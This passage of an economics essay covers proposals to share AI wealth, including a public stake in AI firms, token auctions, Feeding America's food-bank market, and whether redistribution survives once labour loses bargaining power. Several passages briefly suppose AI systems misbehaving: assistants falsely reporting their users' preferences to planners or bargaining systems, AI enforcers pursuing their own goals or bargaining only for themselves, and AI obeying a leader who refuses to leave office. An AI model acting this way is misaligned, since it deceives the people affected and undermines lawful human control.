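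**Investment.** A one-time tax on existing shares would not discourage new investment if investors were sure it would never be repeated. Korinek and Lockwood consider such taxes impractical partly because governments cannot make that promise believable. The bill would also take half of all shares that companies issue later. A company that issued shares to raise $10 billion for a project would have to give the fund the same number of shares for free, so the project would have to be worth more than $20 billion before the private owners gained anything. A company that pays for projects out of profits avoids this problem because the fund bears half the cost, but young AI companies with large losses have no profits to use. Exempting shares sold for new cash would remove most of this disincentive, though the public's stake would then fall below half as companies grew.

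**Political control.** Half the votes is enough to block any decision that needs a majority. Sanders wants the public to have this power so it can stop harmful uses of AI, including ones that destroy jobs. But if the commissioners stopped a robotics firm from replacing delivery drivers, they would also reduce the profits meant to support people who lose their jobs. They could also misuse their votes, for example by favouring companies friendly to the president. The bill limits this risk by allowing no more than four of the seven commissioners to belong to one party, restricting the president's power to remove them, and making them publish their votes. However, the president would choose them from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the House speaker, who can both belong to the president's party.

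**The state as owner and regulator.** Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. If blocking a dangerous system cut AI companies' value by 10%, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion and everyone's annual payment would fall by $82. A government that taxes company profits already has such an interest, but a 50% stake makes it larger, and an annual payment makes voters notice it. Keeping the safety regulator separate from the fund would help, as would giving the regulator a budget that doesn't depend on share prices.

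Public ownership could also help with safety, since a fund that owned half of every laboratory would gain little from one laboratory beating another. But the bill forbids the commissioners from using their votes to coordinate the competitive conduct of rival companies. The ban protects customers from a cartel, but it might also prevent the fund from getting all the laboratories to slow down together, unless a court decided that a shared safety rule was not competitive conduct.

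**Dependence on one sector.** Norway can spread its oil money across thousands of companies, but the value of a fund that has to keep its AI shares would depend on one industry. Korinek and Lockwood give the best reply to this concern: AI shares work as insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares pay little but most people keep their wages, and if AI replaces workers, the shares should pay a lot. The insurance fails if AI replaces workers while competition keeps AI companies' profits low. The $4,800 a month that the family's employers save would then mostly go to customers through lower prices, or to landowners. A fund that invested broadly, together with a land tax, would cover more of these cases than AI shares alone.

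### Support in Washington and among the public

President Trump and Sanders agree that the public should own part of the AI industry but disagree about how. Trump has talked about voluntary stakes, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), while Sanders wants a compulsory tax. Semafor reported in June that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put any AI shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick into a type of sovereign wealth fund. The administration had not decided. It had also just imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, which Semafor's reporter thought could become a step towards public ownership. A company may not feel free to refuse a request for a stake from a government that can restrict its sales.

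Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, counts 30 deals worth $27 billion in which the Trump administration has invested in companies such as Intel and U.S. Steel since January 2025. The income goes to the government with no defined purpose, and Schena, who studies sovereign wealth funds, knows of no rule that would direct income from AI shares to displaced workers. As of 31 July, the administration had made little progress on the national fund that Trump first proposed in February 2025. Sanders's bill had no listed cosponsors when he introduced it (Beecher Local, *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies*, 2026), and Roll Call judged it unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

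The idea is more popular with the public. The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults in June, and news outlets published the results in July. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 69% supported the 50% transfer. In Schena's version, the question asked whether Washington should make AI companies "transfer half of their stock" to a sovereign wealth fund, and described such a fund as one that invests surplus state revenues for long-term savings and economic stability. That description mentions benefits but no costs, such as losses for pension funds that own AI shares. Support fell to 64% when the question named Sanders as a backer (*Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*, InvestmentNews, 2026).

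Other polls suggest that people like the payments more than the ownership. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a separate survey of 1,000 adults, who could choose as many of seven policy ideas as they liked. The most popular idea was to tax AI companies and data centres and pay everyone a dividend, but only 39.9% chose it. A CNBC poll from the same month found voters wary of government ownership of companies in general, according to Opinion Today (2026).

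## Allocating the goods that stay scarce

An extra $1,730 a month would let the clerk's family pay its rent, but it would not determine which family lives in the flat nearest the park. Today that flat goes to whoever will pay the most. Economists judge this rule using the two welfare theorems, and their conclusions depend on whether the theorems' conditions hold.

### The two welfare theorems

Perrier builds on the first welfare theorem, which gives conditions under which competitive markets produce an efficient allocation. An allocation is efficient if no change could help one person without hurting another. The theorem requires that everything people care about has a price, no buyer or seller is large enough to influence that price, buyers know what they are getting, and no transaction harms or benefits outsiders.

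The proof is by contradiction. If a different allocation made one person better off and nobody worse off, the person who gained would be receiving goods that cost more than their income, or they would have bought them already. Everyone else would be receiving goods that cost at least their income, because otherwise they could have bought those goods and something extra. All these goods together would cost more than everybody's total income. But total income equals the value of everything there is to buy, so no such allocation can exist.

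An efficient economy can be very unequal. Even an economy in which one person owns everything is efficient if that person would lose by giving anything away. Under the second theorem, markets can reach any efficient allocation, including a very equal one, if people start with the right amounts of wealth. The main additional conditions are that production does not have large economies of scale and that the government can redistribute wealth without changing how people behave.

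If both welfare theorems hold, a society can handle fairness by changing who starts with what, and leave the rest to prices. But the redistribution must not change how people behave, and that condition is hard to meet. Taxes on the return on capital fail to meet it, while a land tax comes much closer.

Goldstein and Salib base much of their defence of markets on these theorems, so they ask whether the theorems' conditions would still hold in the far future. They expect many market failures to shrink, because AI can make it cheap to negotiate contracts, check quality and detect fraud. Suppose a company's robot vans wake 500 residents at night. The night deliveries earn the company $600 a month, and each resident would pay $2 a month for quiet. Together the residents could offer $1,000, more than the deliveries earn. Nobody would organise that deal today, but AI assistants could. Who pays would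 still depend on whether residents start with a right to quiet or the company starts with a right to make noise.

The deal also depends on honest reporting. Each resident would like the neighbours to pay, so an assistant that serves only its own user might falsely report that its user can sleep through any noise. Making bargaining easier doesn't remove that incentive.

Goldstein and Salib are less convincing on concentrated ownership. They point out that Standard Oil and U.S. Steel do not dominate world markets today, and that trade moves resources to the people who value them most, whoever owned them first. But while trade changes who uses a piece of coast, the first owner still collects the price, which can be very high if people find land hard to replace. Goldstein and Salib reply that high prices encourage people to invent substitutes, but substitutes are easier to invent for oil than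 for coastal land.

### Mises, Lange and Hayek on planning

A government could also assign goods directly instead of using markets. Economists argued for decades about whether this could work. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), Mises accepted that a socialist state could distribute consumer goods. It might give everyone the same coupons, and beer drinkers would then trade with teetotallers. Officials would have to respect the resulting exchange rates. If people swap one cigar for five cigarettes, an office that gives some people three cigarettes in place of a cigar shortchanges them.

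Mises's objection was about machines, materials and other goods used in production. The state would own all of these, so nobody would trade them and they would have no prices. An official choosing between a hydroelectric plant and a larger coal mine would have no common unit for comparing the costs.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that planners could find prices by trial and error. They could start with any prices, then raise the price of whatever ran short and lower the price of whatever piled up.

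Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, shifted the argument from calculation to knowledge. Planners work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in quality and location. Much useful knowledge is specific, such as which ship has a half-empty hold this week, and only someone on the spot has it. Prices let people act on such knowledge without sharing all of it. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and thousands of firms use less tin, though hardly any of them know why. Hayek added that even a single mind that knew everything would need a number for each resource's scarcity, which is in effect a price. Otherwise it would have to rework the whole plan after every small change.

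In an essay published posthumously in 1967, Lange answered his critics by saying that a computer could now solve the planners' equations in less than a second. He still expected shops to sell consumer goods at market prices, and he conceded that some problems were too complex for any computer. His answer does not address Hayek's question of how the planner gets the data.

### The case for an AI planner

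AI could weaken Hayek's argument at this point. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, give two reasons. Sensors and learning systems can record know-how that used to exist only in workers' heads, and computers can process far more of it than any head office could. In their model, a headquarters deals with *N* local managers and can process information about *K* of their operations. Coordination multiplies the return on a manager's investment by λ, and a manager working alone can get a fraction α of the uncoordinated return. If knowledge can move to the centre, central ownership is sure to create more value when

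λ > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + α × (*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1)).

With 100 shops and α = 0.5, coordination has to multiply returns by about 7.6 to meet this condition if headquarters can process only 20 of them. If AI lets it process all 100, a factor of about 1.5 is enough. But if the managers' knowledge can't be transferred, local ownership does better in the model, no matter how much headquarters can process.

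Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this shift in retailing. In the 1980s, the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to decide when each shop should mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987 and later used sales data to generate each store's orders. These are good examples of planning inside a firm, but both companies bought their supplies at market prices and their customers could shop elsewhere, so neither had to find out what people wanted without a market.

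*Max* (Parson 2020) considers an economy run by an AI planner with unlimited computing power. If the planner simply ordered each firm to produce certain quantities, human managers could cut quality or skim off supplies without the planner detecting it. Full automation would greatly reduce this problem if the machines running the factories reported honestly to the planner. Those machines would then hold the local knowledge that Hayek attributed to the person on the spot, and the planner could copy it.

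Parson prefers a planner that leaves markets in place and corrects them. Buyers and sellers agree on a price, and the planner adds a tax or subsidy for the effect on everyone else. A night delivery, for example, might cost $2 extra because it wakes people. This is the strongest case for an AI planner, because it targets the market failures that the first welfare theorem rules out by assumption. Consumers would still have budgets and make their own choices. Parson wants this partly for the sake of liberty, and partly because the planner may have no other way to learn what people want.

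Goldstein and Salib make a similar distinction between aggregating information and eliciting it. They accept that AI may be able to aggregate information without markets. But people cannot fully describe what they want, and they may find out only when they face real products at real prices. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* gives the example of the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979 although its surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. An AI planner could also experiment by putting new products on sale and seeing what people bought. This would answer the Walkman objection, but the planner would still be relying on the choices people make at given prices.

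An AI assistant might know its user's wishes better than the user does, and could in principle report them to a planner, but it may not do so honestly. If the user gives up nothing by asking, an assistant aligned with the user's intent has every reason to say that the user desperately needs the flat by the park. A limited budget discourages exaggeration, because whatever the user spends on the flat is no longer available for anything else.

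Goldstein and Salib go further and argue that even a perfect AI planner could make everyone better off than markets do only by costing less to run. This follows from the first welfare theorem, but only where markets already work, and Parson's planner would be most useful where they don't.

### An auction with equal tokens

A society can keep prices and still give everyone equal purchasing power. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors who divide up an island's resources by auction, each bidding with the same number of clamshells. He considered the result fair if nobody would swap their whole bundle of goods for anyone else's. He called this the envy test, although it has nothing to do with the emotion, as Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023) explains. Economists call the outcome of such an auction a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, and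 *Reformulating Equality of Resources* discusses how closely Dworkin's idea depends on this concept.

Suppose a programmer and a sailor each receive 100 tokens, and there are 100 units of computing and 100 days of coastal land to divide between them. The programmer spends 80 tokens on computing and 20 on the coast, and the sailor does the reverse. Together they spend 100 tokens on each good, so a unit of computing and a day on the coast each cost 1 token. The programmer gets 80 units of computing and 20 days on the coast, and the sailor gets 20 units and 80 days. Each could have bought 50 of both goods but chose not to, so both are better off than with a 50/50 split. Each could also have bought the other's bundle, so neither would swap.

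The table shows what happens if they start with different numbers of tokens but spend the same fractions on each good. The last column scores each person's bundle by the equal amount of both goods that they would like just as much. Splitting both goods evenly would give each person a score of 50.

| Tokens: programmer / sailor | Price of computing | Price of a coastal day | Programmer gets | Sailor gets | Worth to programmer / sailor |
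|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 80 units, 20 days | 20 units, 80 days | 61 / 61 |
| 120 / 80 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 86 units, 27 days | 14 units, 73 days | 68 / 53 |
| 300 / 100 | 2.60 | 1.40 | 92 units, 43 days | 8 units, 57 days | 79 / 38 |

All three rows are efficient, as the first theorem predicts, so efficiency gives no reason to prefer one over another. In the third row, the sailor would have done better with an even split.

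The second row shows a weakness in the envy test. The programmer has 50% more tokens than the sailor, yet the sailor still would not swap bundles, because the programmer's has too few days on the coast. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018) describes the same problem, in which two different sets of prices can both pass the test but leave people satisfied to different degrees. Anyone who thinks the first row is fairer therefore needs an argument for equal budgets that does not rely on the envy test.

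Equal tokens help only when tastes differ. If both people wanted to spend 80 tokens on the coast, a coastal day would cost 1.6 tokens and a unit of computing 0.4, and each person would get 50 days and 50 units. Equal tokens can also be unfair to people with greater needs, such as someone who has to spend half of theirs on a carer. Dworkin proposed letting the islanders buy insurance against disability on equal terms. Another solution is to give larger budgets to people with greater needs.

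### Feeding America's internal market

Since 2005, Feeding America, the largest hunger charity in the United States, has used need-based budgets to divide donated food among more than 200 regional food banks. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes how this system replaced a queue. Prendergast was one of four University of Chicago academics who designed the new system with food bank directors and the charity's staff.

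Under Feeding America's old system, a food bank's place in the queue depended on how much food it had received compared with the poverty in its area. The food bank at the front had four to six hours to accept a truckload, and lost its turn even if it refused. This gave each area about the same weight of food per poor person. But Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' stock and knew little about the rest, so it offered potatoes to an Idaho food bank whose warehouse was already full of them.

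Charging money would have shown which food banks wanted the potatoes, but it would have favoured those good at raising funds. The designers instead created a currency called shares, which food banks can spend only on this food. Each food bank received a starting budget in proportion to local need. Twice a day, food banks submit sealed bids for truckloads, and the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. At midnight, the system redistributes the shares spent that day among all the food banks, again in proportion to need.

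Several rules protect small food banks. They can borrow shares without interest, bid jointly for one truckload, and ask a Feeding America employee to bid for them. A committee can also grant extra shares after an event such as a factory closure. Prices can be negative, so a food bank can earn up to 2,000 shares for taking a load that nobody wants. John Arnold, a director on the design committee, told Prendergast at the start that he was a socialist and did not believe in markets, but he later became one of the system's keenest users.

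The bids showed that food banks valued a pound of cereal as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, whereas under the queue all pounds had counted equally. Food banks with plenty of basic supplies bought small amounts of expensive food or saved their shares. Those that were short of everything bought in bulk and received 66% more of the cheaper foods and 10% more of the expensive ones than before.

*The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022) estimates that this reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Food banks also saved $16 million a year by choosing food closer to home. Altmann's *Choice by Design* simulates both systems using bidding data from 2014 to 2017 and estimates that the gain was equivalent to 32.7% more food. In the simulations, about 88% of food banks are better off, and none is worse off by a statistically significant amount.

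Altmann attributes 36% of the gain to letting food banks show how much they want a load, and 48% to offering many loads at once. A planner could offer many loads at once without a currency, so the gain is not all due to prices. The evidence also covers only about 200 professional buyers sharing out food that others have already produced. It doesn't show whether households would want to bid for homes or medical care, although AI assistants could make the bidding easier.

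A good market does not end scarcity either. KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025) describes a Missouri food bank that needed baby formula after a government shutdown disrupted the usual supply. It won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares, but the formula went to a New York food bank for 40,000 shares, more than the Missouri food bank had in its account.

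### When rationing does better than a cash market

A price can direct goods to the wrong people when a high bid mainly reflects wealth. Goldstein and Salib would correct this with taxes and transfers, but if the transfers are too small, rationing can allocate the goods better than prices do.

A town has 50 places with a human night carer, and 100 people apply for them. A place is worth 10 points of wellbeing to someone with a high need and 6 to someone with a low need. Half of the applicants are rich and half are poor. The poor are sicker, so 35 of them have a high need, compared with 15 of the rich.

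| How much more the rich would pay for the same benefit | Total wellbeing from a cash market | Total wellbeing from a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 500 | 400 |
| 10 times | 360 | 400 |

In the first row, everyone with a high need outbids everyone with a low need, so the market allocates the places perfectly. In the second, all 50 places go to the rich, most of whom have a low need, and even a lottery does better. The outcome switches from the first to the second when the rich will pay more than about 1.7 times as much as the poor for the same benefit. A doctor who could assess need accurately would get 500 in both cases.

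The economist Martin Weitzman similarly concluded in 1977 that prices work better than rationing when people's needs differ widely and their incomes are similar, and that rationing works better when incomes differ widely and needs are similar. If AI makes wealth much more unequal and governments do little to offset it, the case for rationing grows stronger, though adequate cash payments would weaken it.

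Rationing also gives up revenue. If the poor would pay up to $100 for a place, the market price in the second row must be at least $100, so a sale would raise $5,000 or more for the town to share out. In *Redistribution Through Markets* (2021), Piotr Dworczak, Scott Duke Kominers and Mohammad Akbarpour find that taxing sales and giving the money to buyers is better than controlling prices when sellers are richer than buyers, as landlords often are compared with tenants. They find that price controls with rationing can be better when inequality within either group is high and people's behaviour in the market reveals who is poor.

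### Matching goods to mechanisms

These results suggest different mechanisms for different goods. The table assumes that everyone has a basic income but that large differences in wealth remain.

| Good | Mechanism | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Food and other goods that robots make | Cash market | Prices are low and tell producers what to make |
| Homes and ordinary land | Cash rents, with a tax on location value that everyone shares | Tenants differ in where they want to live, and landowners gain from the scarcity |
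| A few exceptional places, such as a famous beach | Equal tokens for dates, or a lottery | Supply is fixed, and cash bids would reserve them for the rich |
| Computing power | Cash market, plus a basic allowance for everyone | High prices encourage firms to build more |
| Energy and minerals | Cash market with pollution taxes or caps | Market prices leave out environmental damage |
| Human care for illness or disability | Assessment of need, with a lottery between equal cases | Doctors can observe much of the need, and cash bids reflect wealth |
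| Concerts and other human services that people choose by taste | Cash market | Tastes vary widely, and officials cannot observe them |
| Status goods | Cash market with a tax | No mechanism can give everyone the top rank |
| Software and drug formulas | Free use, with public money for inventors | One person's use leaves no less for others |
| Political influence | One vote each, with no selling | Every sale would affect people who took no part in it |

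Goods allocated outside the cash market also need a rule on whether recipients may sell them. If a poor patient wins a night carer in the lottery and a rich one offers $600 for the place, both may prefer to trade. A ban on selling would keep the carer with the patient who needs the care more, but would deny that patient money they would rather have. The case for a ban is strong for votes but weak for beach dates, because the seller of a beach date is the only person likely to lose from the sale.

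Carers also have to agree to do the work. A town can assign a robot van to whoever needs it most, but a human carer with an adequate basic income can refuse. The town would have to offer better pay or conditions to have any care places to ration.

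## Making the arrangement last when labour has no bargaining power

Unlike human carers, the clerk and the driver could not bargain by withholding their work once machines did their jobs. A government that still needed workers might pass a law granting them their $1,730 a month, but a later government might see no reason to keep paying.

### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, give two reasons why governments and companies look after ordinary people. People bring in money as taxpayers and workers, and they affect who stays in power by voting or threatening revolt. A state builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. If AI does the work, a school costs as much to run as before but no longer increases tax revenue. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive to invest in people the intelligence curse, after the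 "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. They also expect competition between states to make things worse, because a country that taxes AI companies to fund a basic income could fall behind one that doesn't.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Besides taxes, a government now needs its citizens to serve as soldiers and police, who may refuse an order, and as officials and judges, who use their own judgement in applying the law. AI could fill all of these roles, and each replacement might look like an improvement. Crime might fall and public services might get faster, even as the government became better at predicting and shutting down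 protests. Companies face a similar pressure, since those that insist on close human oversight may lose business to faster rivals.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, the clerk's family still lives well but has little say in what the economy produces or what the government does. In absolute disempowerment, the family can't meet its basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid it for land and energy. The first outcome could lead to the second, because people without a say cannot defend their payments. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A public backlash that stopped progress early enough would leave people with some of their leverage.

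### What happened in countries with oil

Rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource instead of taxes on their citizens' work, differ widely in how they treat their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but figures that Drago and Laine quote from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog make this hard to believe of Oman. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had natural resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person and a single autocrat in power throughout. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

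Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers feared revolt, so they bought support with generous public services. If this is right, oil money alone doesn't determine how a government treats people. But Drago and Laine expect AI to help governments spot nearly all major threats to their power, which would remove the fear that helped Omanis.

Researchers also disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found that greater reliance on resources did not make them more authoritarian. They argued that researchers who compare countries with each other can blame oil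 for problems that predate it. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hinder transitions to democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries from foreign companies. On that view, the harm depends on whether the money goes straight to the government.

Norway is the best-known exception. When it found oil, it had little corruption and had been a stable democracy since 1905. Its national fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine think few countries could copy this, because few are as democratic and well run. They may be too pessimistic about today's rich democracies, which would also have working institutions before the new income arrived. But Norway's situation was easier. Oil provides about 30% of the state's revenue. The country still needed its workers, soldiers and officials as much as before, and there is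 no example yet of a country that needs none of them.

### The price of avoiding a revolt

Suppose the people who own the machines and run the government, whom economists call the elites, pay 20 a year in benefits. A revolt would cost them 100, and the payments remove any risk of one. Paying is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of revolt without the payments would be at least 20%, because 20% of 100 is 20. If the chance is 5%, stopping the payments costs the elites 5 a year on average and saves them 20. They will then keep their promise to pay only if they have some reason other than the risk of revolt.

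Automation can make a revolt both less costly to the elites and less likely. A revolt today also stops production, because the rebels are workers. If machines kept the factories running, a revolt might cost the elites only 60. Automated policing could then make a revolt much less likely.

| Situation | Cost of a revolt | Yearly chance without payments | Expected loss | Is it worth paying 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
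| Today | 100 | 25% | 25 | Yes |
| Machines do the work | 60 | 25% | 15 | No |
| Machines also do the policing | 60 | 5% | 3 | No |
| Same, but the economy is 10 times larger | 600 | 5% | 30 | Yes |

In the last row, the elites have so much more to lose that it is worth paying to avoid even a small risk of revolt. Abundance therefore makes a promised income easier to sustain, provided the payments do not have to grow as fast as the economy. They might have to if rents rose, or if people judged their income against what the rich had. If policing cut the chance of revolt to 1%, the expected loss would be 6, and paying would again not be worthwhile.

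Goldstein and Salib doubt that the risk will fall this far. New technology may give ordinary citizens cheap, powerful weapons, and AI systems that enforce a leader's rule may have their own goals. Neither possibility would help the family much. If any small group can threaten disaster, paying the whole population may not satisfy that group. AI systems that bargain with a leader might bargain only for themselves.

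*Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) gives two reasons why revolts may be rare even without automated policing. In Ova's model, people revolt only after a sharp fall in living standards, and the opportunity passes within about four to nine years as they get used to the new level. A payment that lost 3% of its value each year might never provoke a revolt, even though it would lose 46% over 20 years. Personalised media also make it harder to organise, because people who share a grievance cannot see how many others have it.

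Ova goes too far in suggesting that elites redistribute only as much as the threat of revolt requires. In 2019, inequality before taxes and benefits was nearly the same in the United States, Britain and Finland. Taxes and benefits lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.505 to 0.395 in the United States, from 0.508 to 0.366 in Britain, and from 0.512 to 0.273 in Finland. Finns are unlikely to be closer to revolution than Americans, so differences in how the three countries' political systems work are a more likely explanation.

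### The vote as a commitment

When the threat of revolt comes and goes, people also cannot trust elites to keep paying after the danger has passed. Suppose a successful revolt would give people 10 every year. The elites offer 20 in each year when people are organised enough to revolt, and nothing in other years. The figures below cover ten years, starting with one in which people could revolt.

- **Danger returns one year in five.** The payments come to 56 on average: 20 at once and an average of 4 in each of the next nine years. A revolt would bring 100, so people revolt.
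- **Danger returns four years in five.** The payments come to 164 on average, so people accept them.

In the first case, the elites would gladly promise payments in the quiet years too, but nobody would believe them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that European elites solved this problem by giving poorer people the vote. Once the poor majority set the taxes, it could expect redistribution in quiet years as well. In their model, elites therefore extend the vote when threats are rare, but make payments without extending it when threats are frequent. This may explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of its time, introduced a welfare state instead of extending the vote. If there is never a threat, the elites neither pay nor share power.

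The timing fits the model. Britain widened the right to vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and the Gini coefficient fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* adds that democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands followed the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values and competition within the elite probably contributed too, especially to votes for women.

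*Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* objects that states could not redistribute income through taxes before they extended the vote. Elites may therefore never have had the choice, assumed in the model, between paying people and extending the vote. This weakens the model as an account of history but matters less for its use here, because modern states can easily tax and pay people.

The 2000 model assumes that elites cannot take the vote back, an important assumption for a country that is already democratic. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, drop that assumption and find that redistribution gives elites a motive for a coup, so very unequal societies are less likely to remain democratic. The more tax the owners of machines pay, the more they would gain by ending elections.

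In the lectures *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, Acemoglu (2026) distinguishes de facto power, which people have when they can organise, from de jure power, which formal institutions give them. De facto power often fades, so people use it to win something more durable, such as the vote. Automation could take away their de facto power while leaving the vote in place, but if they then lost the vote, they would have no way to win it back. Acemoglu also considers elites who keep their promises in quiet years because people would otherwise revolt at the next opportunity. The threat of revolt makes larger promises believable, but in his equations the amount elites can credibly promise for quiet years shrinks to zero as those opportunities disappear.

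### Pensioners and others who do not work

Trammell and Ho suggest that the argument so far may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour is worth little to employers, including the elderly, disabled people and the destitute. Trammell and Ho explain this by cooperation among those who pay, which does not require the recipients to work. Each rich person keeps paying taxes because they know that if they cheat, the others' taxes will fund a legal system that makes them pay.

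Public support for people who don't work may still depend on voters who do. A 40-year-old worker who votes for pensions expects to draw one, and may not want to support two elderly parents alone. Neither reason applies to someone who owns thousands of robots. People who have been severely disabled since birth are a better test of whether support can last without bargaining power, because many of them have never had a job. But they too have relatives who work and vote, and any worker could become disabled.

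The balance between payers and recipients would also change. Suppose 70 workers support 30 people at a cost of 10 each. Each worker pays about 4. If 5 owners support 95 people at the same cost, each owner pays 190. The owners may easily afford this, but each has far more to gain by ending it, and five people can organise more easily than 70. The recipients would also gain voting power, because they would be 95% of the voters. Pensions are good evidence that support can outlast a person's usefulness to employers, but weaker evidence of what happens when AI replaces the police, soldiers and officials who enforce the payments and have elderly parents of their own.

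### Whether elections would be enough

Goldstein and Salib rely on those 95% of voters. If AI displaces most workers, demand for redistribution will be widespread, because voters do not want to starve. Goldstein and Salib use selectorate theory, which explains what leaders do by how many supporters they need to stay in power.

Imagine a country of 100 people whose government has 1,000 to spend. It can provide services worth 30 to each person, or give the money to its supporters. A leader who needs only 10 supporters can give each of them 100, which wins more loyalty than the services would. If the leader needs 51 supporters, each would get less than 20, so the services win more loyalty. Democratic leaders need a majority, so they have a reason to serve most people whether or not those people work.

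Goldstein and Salib also dispute the comparison with oil states. Hazem Beblawi, whose work on rentier states Kulveit and colleagues cite, described income that comes from abroad and that few citizens help produce. A typical oil state owns its oil. If citizens owned the AI systems, the government would depend on those citizens for tax revenue, and they could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production. Generous redistribution would let more people become owners. If a single company owned all the AI, voters could tax it heavily or take it over.

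The dependence on owners protects the family only if ownership is widespread. If five people own everything, they can use the same threat to resist the tax that funds the family's income. Taking over the company would require a government that is stronger than the company and still does what voters want.

Selectorate theory also assumes that a leader who loses an election has to leave. Today, a defeated leader who tried to stay would need soldiers, police and officials to obey, and many might refuse. AI systems aligned with the leader's intentions would obey. With them, the leader would need 10 supporters instead of 51, regardless of the constitution. Elections can therefore protect people without economic leverage only if the humans or machines that use force for the state obey the law over the leader.

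Goldstein and Salib give a similar answer to relative disempowerment. They argue that if people receive a large share of income, they will remain the main customers, and businesses will keep making what they want. This argument assumes that the redistribution continues, so it cannot explain why it would.

### Whether property would be safer

The family might feel more secure with $415,000 of its own shares than with a monthly payment from the state. Kulveit's *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) criticises economists for taking such security for granted. In practice, a property right is often a row in a database that a state or company runs. It has value because the state can monitor what people do, has a monopoly on force and is willing to use it to protect owners. Totalitarian and colonial governments have often been unwilling to do so. Anyone who assumes that property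 will be secure after AGI is therefore assuming a particular kind of government, usually without saying so. One of Kulveit's examples is Trammell and Patel's forecast of extreme inequality, which Mowshowitz criticised on similar grounds.

This criticism is sound, and it applies to billionaires as well as to the family, because a government that can delete the family's shares can delete theirs too. Kulveit also calculates that if a forecast relies on ten assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, all ten hold in only 0.6% of cases. That is the forecast's chance of being right only if the assumptions are independent and a mistake in any one ruins the forecast. A model that takes property rights as given is still useful for narrower questions, such as how much the family's shares would pay if the rights held.

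A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* argues that property rights could survive, as one of many possible outcomes. AI systems might keep following their developers' specifications, as they do now, and those specifications would not simply tell them to obey every order from a chief executive. Property could then last because the AI systems respected it, though somebody would still have the power to rewrite the specifications.

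### Four safeguards

**Constitutional entitlements.** A constitution could guarantee a right to an income that only a large majority could repeal and any citizen could enforce in court. Alaska's 2016 dividend cut showed that a payment is not safe just because people are used to it. The right should also guarantee a share of national income, or enough to cover necessities, because a government can let a fixed sum lose its value without repealing anything. This safeguard works only if the government obeys its courts.

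If citizens own shares individually, seizing one family's shares would alarm every other shareholder, including rich and influential ones, and give them a reason to defend the family's rights. A company could still dilute the citizens' stake by issuing new shares to its founders, so the law would have to control new share issues as well as sales.

**Dispersed control of machines.** *The benevolence of the butcher* (2023) argues that shares are "just pieces of paper" if a handful of people control the AI systems. It suggests giving everyone a piece of a cryptographic key that the systems need to act on an order. If an order needed 70% of the pieces, slightly more than 30% of citizens could paralyse the country by withholding theirs, but no one could do it alone. As with off-switches, this would restore something like the power to strike. It would also let a large minority shut down the hospitals,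 and most people might hand their piece to an AI assistant to save time. The post expresses uncertainty about how to make the idea work.

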